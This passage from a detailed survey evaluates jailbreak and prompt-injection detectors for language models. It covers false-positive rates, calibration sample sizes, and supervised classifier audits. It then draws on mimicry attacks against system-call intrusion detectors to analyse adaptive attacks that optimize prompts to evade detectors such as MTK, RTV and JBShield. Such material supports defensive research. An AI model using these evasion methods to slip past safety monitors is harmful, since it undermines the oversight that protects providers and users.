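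This looks like a good trade-off on every model except Mistral. However, the defender had to know about SAA to write the new reference prompts, and anomaly detection is supposed to work without that knowledge. The changes also reduced coverage of attacks the defender wasn't thinking about, which is hard to notice without retesting all the other attack families.

On Mistral, Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts and the Isolation Forest's settings fixed and randomly drew new sets of reference prompts from the same collections. Detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across these sets, while the average AUROC stayed fairly stable. They caution that the differences between reference sets weren't consistently larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, so the reference set isn't always the main source of variation.

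Tehabsim and colleagues also ran the released version of MTK with 50 different random seeds, which determine the reference prompts, the attack sample and the forest. The seeds in the release gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on Llama-2. They don't speculate about the reason, but a defender who installs MTK with new seeds should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones. With every seed, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a TPR below 20% at the 5% target.

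In one case, the cause was three entries with formatting errors among the harmful reference prompts for Llama-2. These entries often turned up near SAA prompts, and the more of them a draw contained, the better MTK ranked SAA. Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC, but the errors had little to do with the missed attacks at the 5% target.

### How far the results reach

The models in this test have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Large current models may represent harmful requests more clearly, which could make detection easier, but the test doesn't show whether they do. Its results are strong evidence about these detectors on small open models and weaker evidence about how well detection could work for a large provider with its own model and traffic.

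The attacks were published prompts that had not been adapted to the detectors. Attackers who do adapt their prompts would probably be harder to catch, so the detection rates are optimistic in this respect. The rates may also make the detectors look less useful than they are, because a missed prompt often does little harm. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only 3 contained instructions that somebody could act on.

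The averages also depend on how one counts families. Three of the twelve are versions of PAP, which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, and the smallest family has 19 prompts but counts as much as one with 500. The test also does not compare detectors fairly, because HiddenDetect and most of the GradSafe results come from adapted versions. These problems do not affect the finding about thresholds, which concerns only harmless prompts. But ToxicChat and WildChat sample users who tried free chatbots, and a bank's or a programmer's assistant would receive other kinds of prompts.

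### Classifiers that companies use

Supervised classifiers could in principle do better, since developers can train them on many attacks and adjust them for production. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) audits five of them: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4.

Punjabi treats a filter as a statistical test of the hypothesis that a prompt is harmless. An alarm rejects the hypothesis, so a false alarm is a Type I error. A proper test lets its user choose the rate of these errors in advance, but the default thresholds of the five classifiers don't guarantee any particular rate. At those thresholds, the classifiers in the audit rejected between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of harmless prompts.

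The 150 original prompts were harmless ones that look malicious, taken from XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench, so ordinary traffic should cause far fewer false alarms. When Punjabi set a separate threshold for each prompt to control the errors, the FPR fell to 11–23%, but detection of attacks in JailbreakBench, a standard test, also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of the attacks. The other four classifiers caught only 10–14%, so those four were about as likely to flag a harmless look-alike as an attack.

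Researchers have tested detectors at low FPRs more thoroughly for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. An injection differs from a jailbreak because it hides in data that an application reads, and its instruction may be harmless in itself, but the detectors are often similar. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, tested Meta's PromptGuard on about 24,000 examples. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of injections with an FPR of 2.9%. To lower the FPR to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, where PromptGuard caught 12.8%. At an FPR of 0.1%, it caught 9.4%. Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% at an FPR of 1% on its own test data.

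A threshold so close to 1 means that PromptGuard gives many harmless inputs almost the highest possible score. Some of the other detectors in the test could not reach an FPR of 0.1% or 0.05% at any threshold, because they gave too many harmless inputs the top score.

Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector, also called PromptShield, on a mixture that included ordinary chatbot conversations. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did much better:

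| FPR | PromptGuard | PromptShield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 65.3% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 47.5% |

These figures somewhat favour PromptShield. Its training data contained the same general types of injection as the test data, though with different wording and sources. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data, which they later advised others not to do. Even so, the results suggest that a supervised detector can work at FPRs well below 1% on the kinds of input it was trained on. If 1 input in 10,000 were an attack, PromptShield's precision at an FPR of 0.05% would still be only about 9%, and it would miss more than half of the attacks.

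More training data helped PromptShield mainly at low false positive rates. When the training set was cut from 20,000 examples to 1,000, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.981, but the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 65% to 28%.

Newer detectors have improved too. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen of them on text that an AI agent receives from its tools, such as calendar entries and confirmation messages. At an FPR of 1%, the best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of injections on one benchmark and all of them on another. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, the successor to PromptGuard, caught 69% and 58%. In Fomin's test, Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts.

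A detector that did well on one test could do poorly on another. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of injections on a benchmark that had supplied some of its training data, but only 2% on one of the agent benchmarks. At its default threshold, it also gave the highest possible score to the message "Password updated." Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs on the same agent benchmark. Because agents usually read several outputs for each task, this would have stopped 69% of the tasks. Its FPR on emails was only 1.2%, so testing it only on emails would not have revealed the problem.

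### How many harmless prompts a test needs

A test can establish a low FPR only if it includes enough harmless prompts. Suppose that a detector's true FPR is *f*, and that a tester runs it on *n* independent harmless prompts. The probability of seeing no false alarm is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If this probability is 5% or less, a clean result is good evidence that the FPR is below *f*. The number of prompts this takes is

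*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

because log 0.05 is about −3 and log(1 − *f*) is about −*f* when *f* is small. This is the "rule of three", and it gives the sample sizes below. If the detector flags even one harmless prompt, the tester needs about 60% more to support the same claim.

| FPR to establish with 95% confidence | Harmless prompts needed with no false alarm | With one false alarm |
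|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Published tests are often much smaller. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that its guard against prompt injection flagged none of 110 realistic harmless inputs, and correctly adds that the FPR could be as high as 2.7%. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) concludes that filters can reliably detect most jailbreaks. It uses 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Even if a filter flagged none of the 417 harmless prompts, its FPR on such prompts could be as high as about 0.7%.

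Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts, but a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01% requires about 150 times as many. Even for an FPR of 1%, 200 prompts are too few, because if the operator set the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores, there would still be a 13% chance that the true FPR was above 1%. For real users' prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues used about 1,000 to set the threshold and 500 to check it, which is reasonable for the 1% and 5% targets they were studying. At a target of 1%, the measured FPR ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or 2 to 10 flagged prompts out of 500.

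The usual rule for choosing a threshold ignores this uncertainty. With 200 calibration prompts and a target FPR of 5%, it leaves 10 prompts above the threshold, and the true FPR will then be higher than 5% more than half the time. Gao uses a more cautious rule, requiring 95% confidence that the true FPR is within the limit. For 200 prompts and a limit of 5%, this rule would leave only 4 above the threshold. If there are too few prompts, no threshold qualifies, which happened in one of Gao's tests with only 23 independent harmless cases.

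An operator who correctly allows for a small calibration set will set a higher threshold, which misses more attacks. Detection of a single well-separated attack can still look stable. Derya and Sunar recalibrated RTV on five random sets of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and it caught at least 99.4% of the attack prompts each time. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one lucky sample, but none of the sets was large enough to establish an FPR of 1%.

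Larger collections of harmless prompts exist. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests a detector for multi-turn attacks on 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all from WildChat. The detector flagged 121, or 1.2%, and a sample of that size narrows the rate to between about 1.0% and 1.4%. The full WildChat dataset has more than 2.6 million prompts, so outside researchers could test for a false positive rate of 0.01% if they had the computing power to run each detector on enough of them.

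A large provider can easily collect a sample of 30,000 prompts, since a chatbot that receives 10 million a day gets that many in about four minutes. When attacks are very rare, nearly every prompt in the sample is harmless, so staff only need to read the few that the filter flags and count the false alarms. If the FPR is near 0.01%, there will be about three false alarms.

The harder requirement is that the prompts be independent and resemble future traffic. Thirty thousand prompts from a few hundred users give a much less reliable estimate of the FPR than the same number from different people. One person's prompts tend to share a language, a subject and a style, so a filter that wrongly flags one of them is likely to flag others. Four minutes of traffic in the middle of the European night would also contain few European users. Collecting more prompts from the wrong source doesn't help, since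 a million Dolly prompts would only make the estimate of the FPR on Dolly more precise.

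## Mimicry attacks in intrusion detection

Most of these detection rates come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector. By the late 1990s, researchers had described ways to evade intrusion detectors that monitor network traffic, but they had paid less attention to detectors that monitor the programs on a computer. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) examined whether an attacker who knew how a well-known anomaly detector worked could evade it altogether. They used the term "mimicry attack" for an attack altered so that the detector accepts it as normal but it still does its harm. The name comes from an analogy with the immune system, which would treat a successful mimic as part of the body.

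A mimicry attack has to resemble normal use. An attacker who faces a signature detector, by contrast, only has to make the attack differ from the descriptions of known attacks, and almost any change will do. Wagner and Soto considered this kind of evasion too easy to be worth studying.

Mimicry also differs from poisoning because it changes only the attack, not the detector. If a detector keeps learning after installation, an attacker can poison it by introducing bad behaviour in small doses until the detector treats it as normal. Wagner and Soto excluded poisoning from their experiment by training the detector from scratch on data that contained no attacks.

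Finally, an attacker can set off so many false alarms that operators stop reading them. The real attack may then raise an alarm, but nobody acts on it. A mimicry attack raises no alarm, so even an attentive operator would miss it.

### A detector that stores runs of six calls

Stephanie Forrest and colleagues at the University of New Mexico introduced the detector in 1996. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data over a network. A program can do little lasting damage to the rest of a computer without system calls.

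During training, the detector records a program's calls in normal use and stores every run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards, it checks every run of six consecutive calls the program makes and counts each one that isn't in the store as a mismatch. A mail program that suddenly started accepting network connections and launching other programs would probably cause several mismatches.

Wagner and Soto tested a version called pH, mainly because it was the only one whose source code they could get. pH also slows a program down as mismatches accumulate. With *m* mismatches among the recent calls, it delays each call by 2ᵐ units of time, so 20 mismatches make the delay about a million times as long as with none.

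The detector uses only the order of the system calls. It doesn't record whether a call succeeded or what it applies to, so opening a public file looks the same as opening the password file. Some harm involves no unusual calls. In Wagner and Soto's example, a hijacked mail program changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the head of a company.

### When mimicry is possible

Let *A* be the set of all sequences of calls that the detector accepts without an alarm, and *M* the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

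*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

Any sequence in the overlap is a working mimicry attack. Signature detectors are easy to avoid because they accept everything that doesn't match a signature, which makes *A* so large that it almost always contains some version of the attack.

A small example shows how an attacker can get into the overlap. Suppose that letters stand for calls and that the detector checks pairs of letters instead of runs of six. In normal use it recorded three sequences:

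*xabz*, *zaby*, *cay*

The attacker needs *x* followed at some point by *y*, and the other letters don't affect that goal. The pair *xy* never occurs in the recordings, so it raises an alarm. But *xa* and *ay* both occur, so *xay* passes, even though the program never produced it in normal use.

The letter *a* is what Wagner and Soto call a no-op, a step without any effect that matters to the attacker. If *N* is the set of such steps and the attack consists of the steps *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, then *M* includes every sequence of the form

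*N*\* *m*₁ *N*\* *m*₂ *N*\* … *N*\* *m*ₙ *N*\*

where *N*\* means any number of no-ops, including none. In real systems *N* is large. Because the detector ignores whether a call succeeded, an attacker can use calls that are bound to fail as padding. Wagner and Soto found only six calls that they couldn't neutralise in some such way, and an attacker could usually include four of those anyway.

### Searching for a mimicry attack by machine

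A computer can check the condition if the detector is finite-state, meaning it needs only a fixed amount of memory. This detector needs only the previous five calls to judge the next one. The attack can be described similarly, by how many steps the attacker has completed. A no-op leaves that number unchanged.

The search program combines the two descriptions into states, each consisting of the last five calls and the number of completed steps. It starts at the moment the attacker gains control, follows every call that raises no alarm, and records the states it reaches. If it reaches a state in which all steps are complete, the path to that state is a mimicry attack. If it runs out of new states first, no such attack exists. In the example with letters, the search starts with *x* completed, adds *a* without an alarm, then adds *y* and finishes.

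The number of states is finite, so the search always ends. Wagner and Soto's tests had at most a few tens of thousands of combined states, and the search took less than a second.

Defenders can run the same search before they install a detector. If the search finds nothing, that proves no mimicry attack exists among the variants in *M*. But the defenders have to define *M*, and an attacker may think of a variant they left out. This is a much bigger problem for prompts, because nobody can list every wording of a harmful request.

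### The experiment

Wagner and Soto trained pH on an FTP server, a program for transferring files, by running hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then chose a published attack on that server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it.

Their first attempts to hide the attack failed. They merged some repeated steps into one and allowed any amount of padding, but the search found that *A* ∩ *M* was empty. Padding could not help because no path of normal runs could reach three of the calls the attack used.

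Wagner and Soto then changed the attack itself. None of the three calls was essential, and they found other steps that would do similar harm. With this larger *M*, the search found a sequence with no mismatches. It contained more than 130 calls; eight carried out the attack and the rest were padding. Finding it took a few hours once the software was ready. They confirmed the result with stide, a stricter detector from the same family, which also reported no mismatches.

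The experiment showed that a mimicry attack on this detector was possible in principle, but not how practical one would be. Wagner and Soto never built the sequence into a working attack or ran it on a protected machine. They tested one attack on one server and one operating system, and assumed the attacker already knew the stored runs.

An attacker needs only part of *A*, which makes that assumption less demanding. The same program tends to behave similarly on similar machines, so an attacker could collect the stored runs from several machines and use only the runs that all the machines share. Wagner and Soto didn't measure how well this would work. But they trained the detector on little besides downloads, and a server with more varied users would have a larger store of normal runs, and so a larger *A*.

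### Longer windows

An obvious response is to check longer runs. In the example with letters, a detector that also checks runs of three would flag *xay*, which never occurred in the recordings. The table shows the shortest attack that would pass as the window grows:

| Longest run checked | Shortest attack that passes | Padding needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | *xay* | 1 letter |
| 3 letters | *xaby* | 2 letters |
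| 4 letters | none | – |

The detector with a window of three accepts *xaby* because *xab* and *aby* both occur in the recordings. With a window of four, the detector rejects every sequence from *x* to *y*, whatever padding the attacker inserts between them.

Nobody had a good explanation of why Forrest's group needed a window of six. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the number to a single recording. They defined a minimal foreign sequence as one that never occurs in normal use although all its shorter parts do. With a window of two, the detector misses *xay* because *xa* and *ay* both occur in normal use. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into artificial data and tried windows of 2 to 15. The detector found each sequence only if the window was at least as long as the sequence.

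In the original sendmail data that Tan and Maxion examined, every attack recording but one contained a minimal foreign sequence of length two. The shortest in the exception had length six. Without that recording, detecting every attack would not have required a window of six. A defender can't find the right length from normal data alone, because foreign sequences are, by definition, absent from it. Tan and Maxion were unsure whether the attack had caused the sequence of six or the training data had been too sparse. Their early results suggested that attackers could make an attack's foreign sequences longer than the window or avoid producing them.

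Longer windows also cause more false alarms, since harmless use produces more new runs of ten calls than of six. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured this on the server program `named`, with 21 days of recordings for training and 12 for testing. They compared storing exact runs with using lookahead pairs, the method pH uses. For each call, this method lists separately which calls have occurred one place earlier, two places earlier and so on. It accepts any combination of entries from these lists, even if the combination never occurred.

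| Window | False alarms a day, exact runs | False alarms a day, lookahead pairs | Runs accepted, exact runs | Runs accepted, lookahead pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.1 | 0.26 | 958 | 9.4 million |
| 10 | 34 | 0.94 | 2,440 | 2.7 trillion |
| 16 | 135 | 2.7 | 7,360 | 8.5 × 10²⁰ |

At a window of six, lookahead pairs cut false alarms by a factor of about 35 but accept nearly 10,000 times as many runs. In earlier tests, the two methods detected ordinary attacks about equally well at windows of six to ten, so the extra runs matter mainly when an attacker deliberately looks for them.

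Inoue and Somayaji also tried a compromise in which the detector checks only some positions in a long window and keeps those positions secret. With exact runs and a window of 20, checking eight random positions gave about 4 false alarms a day instead of 307. An attacker who doesn't know the positions would have to get all 20 right. Inoue and Somayaji expected that discovering the positions by trial and error would take up to thousands of attempts and alert the administrators. The protection depends on the positions staying secret, and no window, however long, can detect an attack that copies the complete order of calls from a normal session.

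### Where a call comes from

Other researchers made the detector record more about each system call. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors that also use memory addresses to check which part of the program made the call. They measured how difficult mimicry was by the length of the shortest sequence of calls that contains the attack and passes the detector.

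If a detector uses more information about each call, or a longer memory of past calls, and is otherwise unchanged, *A* can only shrink, so mimicry attacks become longer or impossible. On one version of the Apache web server, an attack with six essential steps needed a sequence of 28 calls when the detector checked the addresses and kept track of one previous call. When it kept track of two previous calls, no mimicry attack could include those steps.

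Reading the addresses added just under 6% to the running time of a demanding test job. But Gao and colleagues also showed that an attacker can forge the addresses, a possibility earlier researchers had largely dismissed. Forgery makes the attack larger because it has to carry the false addresses, which for one server came to several kilobytes in some settings. That may be more than the attacker has room for. Gao and colleagues assumed that the training data covered everything the program normally does, so their results can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the stricter detectors would raise.

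Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) automated part of the work of creating mimicry attacks in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, and exploited three vulnerable programs without being detected by the leading monitors of the time. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) responded in *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* with a defence based on a map of the possible paths through a program's code.

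### What a call asks for

Padding works because the detector judges calls by their order. *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) describes a detector that judges each call separately by its arguments, the details passed with the call, such as the name of the file to open. The detector learns the usual length, characters, structure and values of these arguments. It then checks each call against what it has learned and combines the results into a probability that the call is anomalous. Adding harmless calls before or after a suspicious one doesn't change that probability.

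On a standard set of recordings, the detector found all 25 attacks that exploited weaknesses in programs, with 39 false alarms in about 128,000 calls. Forrest's method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. On the research group's mail server, the new detector raised 15 false alarms in five days. Checking the arguments used more processing power, but the difference was noticeable only at call rates far higher than a busy file server produced.

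Mutz and colleagues also tested the attack that Wagner and Soto started from. The detector flagged 86 calls, and Mutz and colleagues point out that padding would not have hidden any of them. But Wagner and Soto had also replaced some of the steps, and 84 of the 86 alarms came from a type of call that their final version no longer used. The replacement steps might well have had unusual arguments too, but the test doesn't show whether they did.

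An attacker could also imitate normal arguments, as Mutz and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest running their detector alongside one that checks the order of calls. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sets that the two detectors accept, a mimicry attack must then lie in

*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *M*

which can't be larger than the overlap for either detector alone. The price is that the operator receives the false alarms of both.

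### The break-in can raise alarms

Wagner and Soto began their search at the moment the attacker takes control of the program. They assumed the break-in itself leaves no trace in the system calls. This is true of some break-ins, such as one in which an overlong input overwrites part of the program's memory.

Later experiments on four Linux programs found that the assumption often fails. Until the attacker has full control, the program still runs its own code and may react to malformed input in unusual ways. In an attack on an FTP server, the break-in caused nearly three quarters of all mismatches. Even if the attacker had perfectly disguised everything after the break-in, about 3% to 25% of the runs in the four attacks would still have been mismatches.

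An attacker can rewrite the later steps quite freely, but changing the break-in may require a different weakness in the program. A detector such as pH could therefore stall the program before the harmful steps begin, because its delays grow quickly when mismatches occur close together. But pH would also stall a legitimate user whose session produced a similar cluster of mismatches, and it would not stop an attacker who found a way to break in without triggering long delays.

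### Whether mimicry was the main problem

In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argued that false alarms and the need for training had kept anomaly detectors out of use, and that the focus on mimicry had made matters worse. Detectors that recorded more about each call to resist mimicry needed more training data and tended to raise more false alarms.

Some researchers avoided false alarms by deriving the permitted behaviour from the program's code instead of from recordings. Such a detector accepts everything the code allows, including rarely used features that an attacker can abuse. Most of the attacks in Forrest's original tests abused existing features or mistakes of this kind. According to Inoue and Somayaji, only one of them could reasonably have been turned into a mimicry attack, and it was also the only one that a code-based detector could reasonably have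 caught.

They also pointed out that virus scanners and firewalls are widely used even though people can get around them, because they stop many attacks without much trouble for users. This is a good argument for using an imperfect detector, although Somayaji had a stake in it because he had developed pH. It is a weaker reason to disregard mimicry. Attackers have little reason to disguise an attack from a detector that few people run, but Wagner and Soto expected them to start once such detectors became popular. The attack Wagner and Soto had picked already included steps to escape a common protective measure, whether or not the target used it.

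### Why fewer false alarms make mimicry cheaper

False alarms and mimicry are connected through the threshold. If each sequence *t* has a score *s*(*t*), the sequences that the detector accepts at a threshold τ are

*A*(τ) = { *t* : *s*(*t*) ≤ τ }

If the operator raises the threshold from τ to τ′, every sequence that passed before still passes, and others may too. So *A*(τ) is a subset of *A*(τ′).

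Now let *c*(*t*) be what the sequence *t* costs the attacker. This can include the padding, the time it takes to find the sequence, and any part of the original goal that the attacker has to give up. The cost of the cheapest successful mimicry attack is

*C*(τ) = min { *c*(*t*) : *t* in *A*(τ) ∩ *M* }

or infinite if the overlap is empty. The minimum over a larger set can't be higher than the minimum over a smaller set inside it, so

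*C*(τ′) ≤ *C*(τ)

Raising the threshold can therefore make the shortest successful mimicry attack shorter, but never longer. In the example with letters and pairs, the attacker needs the three letters of *xay* if the detector allows no mismatches, but if it allows one, *xy* passes without padding.

Real detectors in this family allowed some mismatches to reduce false alarms. One proposal was to raise an alarm only after about seven mismatches, and another was to do so only when at least 6 of the last 20 runs were mismatches. Wagner and Soto showed that their search can handle both rules if each state also records recent mismatches. Their sequence had no mismatches, so it would have passed at any threshold, but a detector that allowed mismatches might have accepted a version with much less padding.

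When attacks are rare, the operator needs a high threshold to limit false alarms. To reach the false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.009% at which half of the chatbot's alarms are real, the operator has to accept nearly all unusual but harmless prompts, and an attacker can exploit this tolerance. If the operator of the invented detector from the first section raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, an attacker only has to lower a prompt's score to 0.95 instead of 0.50.

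The inequality applies to one detector with a fixed score. A better score can reduce false alarms and make mimicry harder at the same time, as Mutz and colleagues seem to have done against padding. The inequality also doesn't give the size of the drop in cost. Between two thresholds, the cost may stay the same or fall from infinite to almost nothing. Measuring the drop requires a search for the lowest-cost attack at each threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) on unadapted attacks doesn't measure it.

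Successful mimicry also makes the base-rate problem worse. At an FPR of 0.009%, the chatbot's filter raises about 900 real and 900 false alarms a day. If half of the attackers switch to mimicry that always works, the filter catches 450 attacks while the false alarms stay at 900. Precision falls from 50% to 33%. Total alarms fall from 1,800 to 1,350, which an operator could mistake for a decline in attacks.

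## Prompt detectors against attackers who know how they work

Wagner and Soto's condition for a mimicry attack also applies to prompts. *A* is now the set of prompts that the filter accepts, and *M* is the set of prompts that make the model give the attacker the harmful help. A mimicry attack exists if some prompt is in both sets, but showing that the sets don't overlap is much harder for prompts than for system calls.

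### Mimicry in language

Wagner and Soto could list the steps their attack needed and the harmless calls that might go between them. An attacker who writes in English has far more options, so no defender can list all of *M*. A request with 20 places where any of three words would do has 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion, before the attacker changes the setting, the order of the sentences or the language.

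Wagner and Soto could also be sure that their search had missed nothing within the variants they listed, because the detector they tested keeps only five calls in memory. No such search is possible for prompts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a program would have to run the model to find out what each one does. Failing to find a mimicry attack on a prompt filter therefore doesn't show that none exists.

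*M* has no sharp boundary either. A model may answer with a warning and half the steps, or with confident instructions that don't work. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Researchers mostly use another program to grade the answers, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that these grades don't reliably reflect practical harm.

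The defender has an advantage that operators of intrusion detectors lacked, because a well-trained model may refuse a harmful prompt that the filter misses. An operating system carries out any call that a program has permission to make. The attacker's prompt must both pass the filter and work on the model, so better refusal training shrinks *M* even if the filter stays the same.

### Whether the two demands conflict

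Having to pass the filter and still jailbreak the model makes mimicry harder only if the changes that get a prompt past the filter also make it less effective on the model. A perplexity filter hardly forces that trade-off, because it accepts fluent text, and a fluent role-play can jailbreak a model at least as well as gibberish. The attackers in *Breaking the Assumptions* didn't know which defence was in place, and the perplexity filter still missed every successful jailbreak.

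Evading a detector sometimes also helps an attacker jailbreak the model. HiddenDetect flags prompts whose hidden states show signs of refusal. Since a jailbreak is an attempt to prevent refusal, weakening those signs helps the attacker do both.

Evading a detector is more likely to conflict with the jailbreak if the detector also measures something that the attacker can't change without spoiling the jailbreak. MTK ranks a prompt's neighbours at every layer, and RTV compares a prompt's refusal signals with two normal profiles. Both papers claim that their detectors measure something of this kind, and both test the claim against attackers with full knowledge of the detector.

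### Adaptive tests of MTK and its rivals

Zhang and colleagues adapted the suffix attack GCG to each of five detectors, with the aim of making the model comply while keeping the detector's score low. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 200 harmless prompts, then tested the detector on 500 attack prompts and 500 harmless ones.

The table compares the adapted attacks with ordinary GCG prompts. Of the detectors in it, SaP learns a region of hidden states at one layer that counts as safe. The last two columns estimate how often an adapted prompt would both pass the detector and work on the model:

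| Detector | Ordinary GCG flagged, Llama-2 | Adapted attack flagged, Llama-2 | Adapted attack flagged, Vicuna | Attack succeeds, Llama-2 | Attack succeeds, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

HiddenDetect did worse than a detector that flags prompts at random. On Llama-2, it flagged 4% of the attacks and 9% of the harmless prompts. MTK's detection rate also fell, but it still caught most attacks.

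The success estimates could be too low, because they are based on the assumption that a jailbreak's chance of escaping the detector is unrelated to whether it works on the model. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, the jailbreaks that worked on two Llama models tended to be harder to detect.

MTK is difficult to attack with GCG because it uses ranks. GCG estimates which small changes to a prompt would bring the attacker closer to their goal, but a rank stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to optimize smoother quantities that they hoped would change with the rank. They tried three of these on Llama-2, each with nine balances between evading the detector and jailbreaking the model.

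MTK caught 85% of the attacks on average over these 27 settings, ranging from 29% to 100%. When detection fell to 29%, the model complied with 21% of the prompts, so the estimated success rate was 15%, and this rate never exceeded 19% in any setting. There seems to be a conflict between evading the detector and getting the model to comply, as a defender would hope.

But the results could also mean that the attacks were poor. With one of the three substitute quantities, giving evasion more weight should have lowered MTK's detection rate. Instead the rate rose from 75% to 100%, while the share of prompts that worked on the model fell from 75% to zero. Getting worse at both aims suggests that the search had broken down, so the result is weak evidence that *A* and *M* barely overlap. An attacker who rewrites a prompt in plain language and checks the result doesn't need the score to change smoothly.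 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt among harmless neighbours at every layer.

The threshold also matters, because an FPR of 5% means many false alarms on a large chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that MTK caught 74% of ordinary GCG prompts at an FPR of 1% and 19% at 0.1%. They didn't report results for adaptive attacks at these lower FPRs, but raising the threshold can't make mimicry harder. The detection rate of 85% therefore doesn't apply to a filter with few false alarms.

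### The adaptive test of RTV

Derya and Sunar gave their attacker complete knowledge of RTV, including its threshold, and allowed up to 600 rounds of search for each harmful request. They built two adaptive attacks and tried each on 100 requests to Llama-3-8B. The better attack succeeded on 7% of requests. With only 100 requests, its true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%.

They compare this with JB-GCG, their earlier attack on the detector JBShield, which succeeded 53.4% of the time. The attack on RTV used 13 times as much computation, measured in rounds of search (an average of 514.5 against 39.6). That average mainly reflects failures, because most attempts on RTV failed and ran close to the limit. Successful attempts took 181 rounds on average, less than five times as many as JB-GCG.

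The cost looks much higher if one counts the search needed per success:

514.5 / 0.07 ≈ 7,350 rounds for RTV

39.6 / 0.534 ≈ 74 rounds for JBShield

That is a factor of about 100. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of several requests could lower the factor by giving up early on the difficult ones. An attacker who needs one particular answer would usually not have found a working prompt within 600 rounds.

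Derya and Sunar report that about 95% of the adapted prompts still got the model to comply, so almost all the difficulty lay in getting past RTV. They attribute this to a conflict at layer 18, where suppressing refusal supposedly pushes a prompt away from the harmless profile. This explanation is doubtful because the model answers harmless prompts, so suppressing refusal should bring an attack closer to them. They also report that harmful prompts lie less far along the refusal direction on average than harmless ones, which is impossible under their definition of that direction as the harmful average minus the harmless average.

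Their more convincing explanation is that the model keeps transforming the hidden states after layer 18, so an attacker who gets them right at that layer has little control over them at layers 25 and 32. If so, RTV is strong because it checks several layers at once, and it could be weaker against attacks that affect all the layers together.

A fluent prompt may do this without any search for a suffix. RTV caught only 29 of 50 fluent prompts from PAIR, even though they weren't written to evade it. The test measured only detection, so some of the 21 missed prompts may not have worked on the model. Still, the 42% miss rate shows that the 7% is not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. The 7% applies only to attacks that add a suffix to a fixed request.

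### Favourable results from the designers

The favourable results for MTK and RTV both come from the people who built them. Even an honest designer has little reason to spend another month improving a failed attack, while a real attacker may have a strong reason to. A successful attack is good evidence whoever carried it out, provided that others can repeat it, but the value of a failed attack as evidence depends on how much effort went into it. The collapse of HiddenDetect in Zhang and colleagues' tests is therefore more informative than MTK's survival.

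JBShield's designers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded, but Derya and Sunar later designed an attack that succeeded 53.4% of the time, or 30.7% when JBShield also altered the model's hidden states to restore refusal. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind didn't help much, since the attack still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time. However, Derya and Sunar were promoting a rival detector, and JBShield's designers had not described their own adaptive test in enough detail to compare the two tests.

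No independent adaptive test of MTK or RTV seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The retest by Tehabsim and colleagues used fixed attacks, but MTK failed to catch SAA on Llama-3, a model that Zhang and colleagues left out of their adaptive tests. That failure is a reason for caution because nobody had designed the SAA prompts to evade MTK, and a deliberate search might find other prompts that it accepts.

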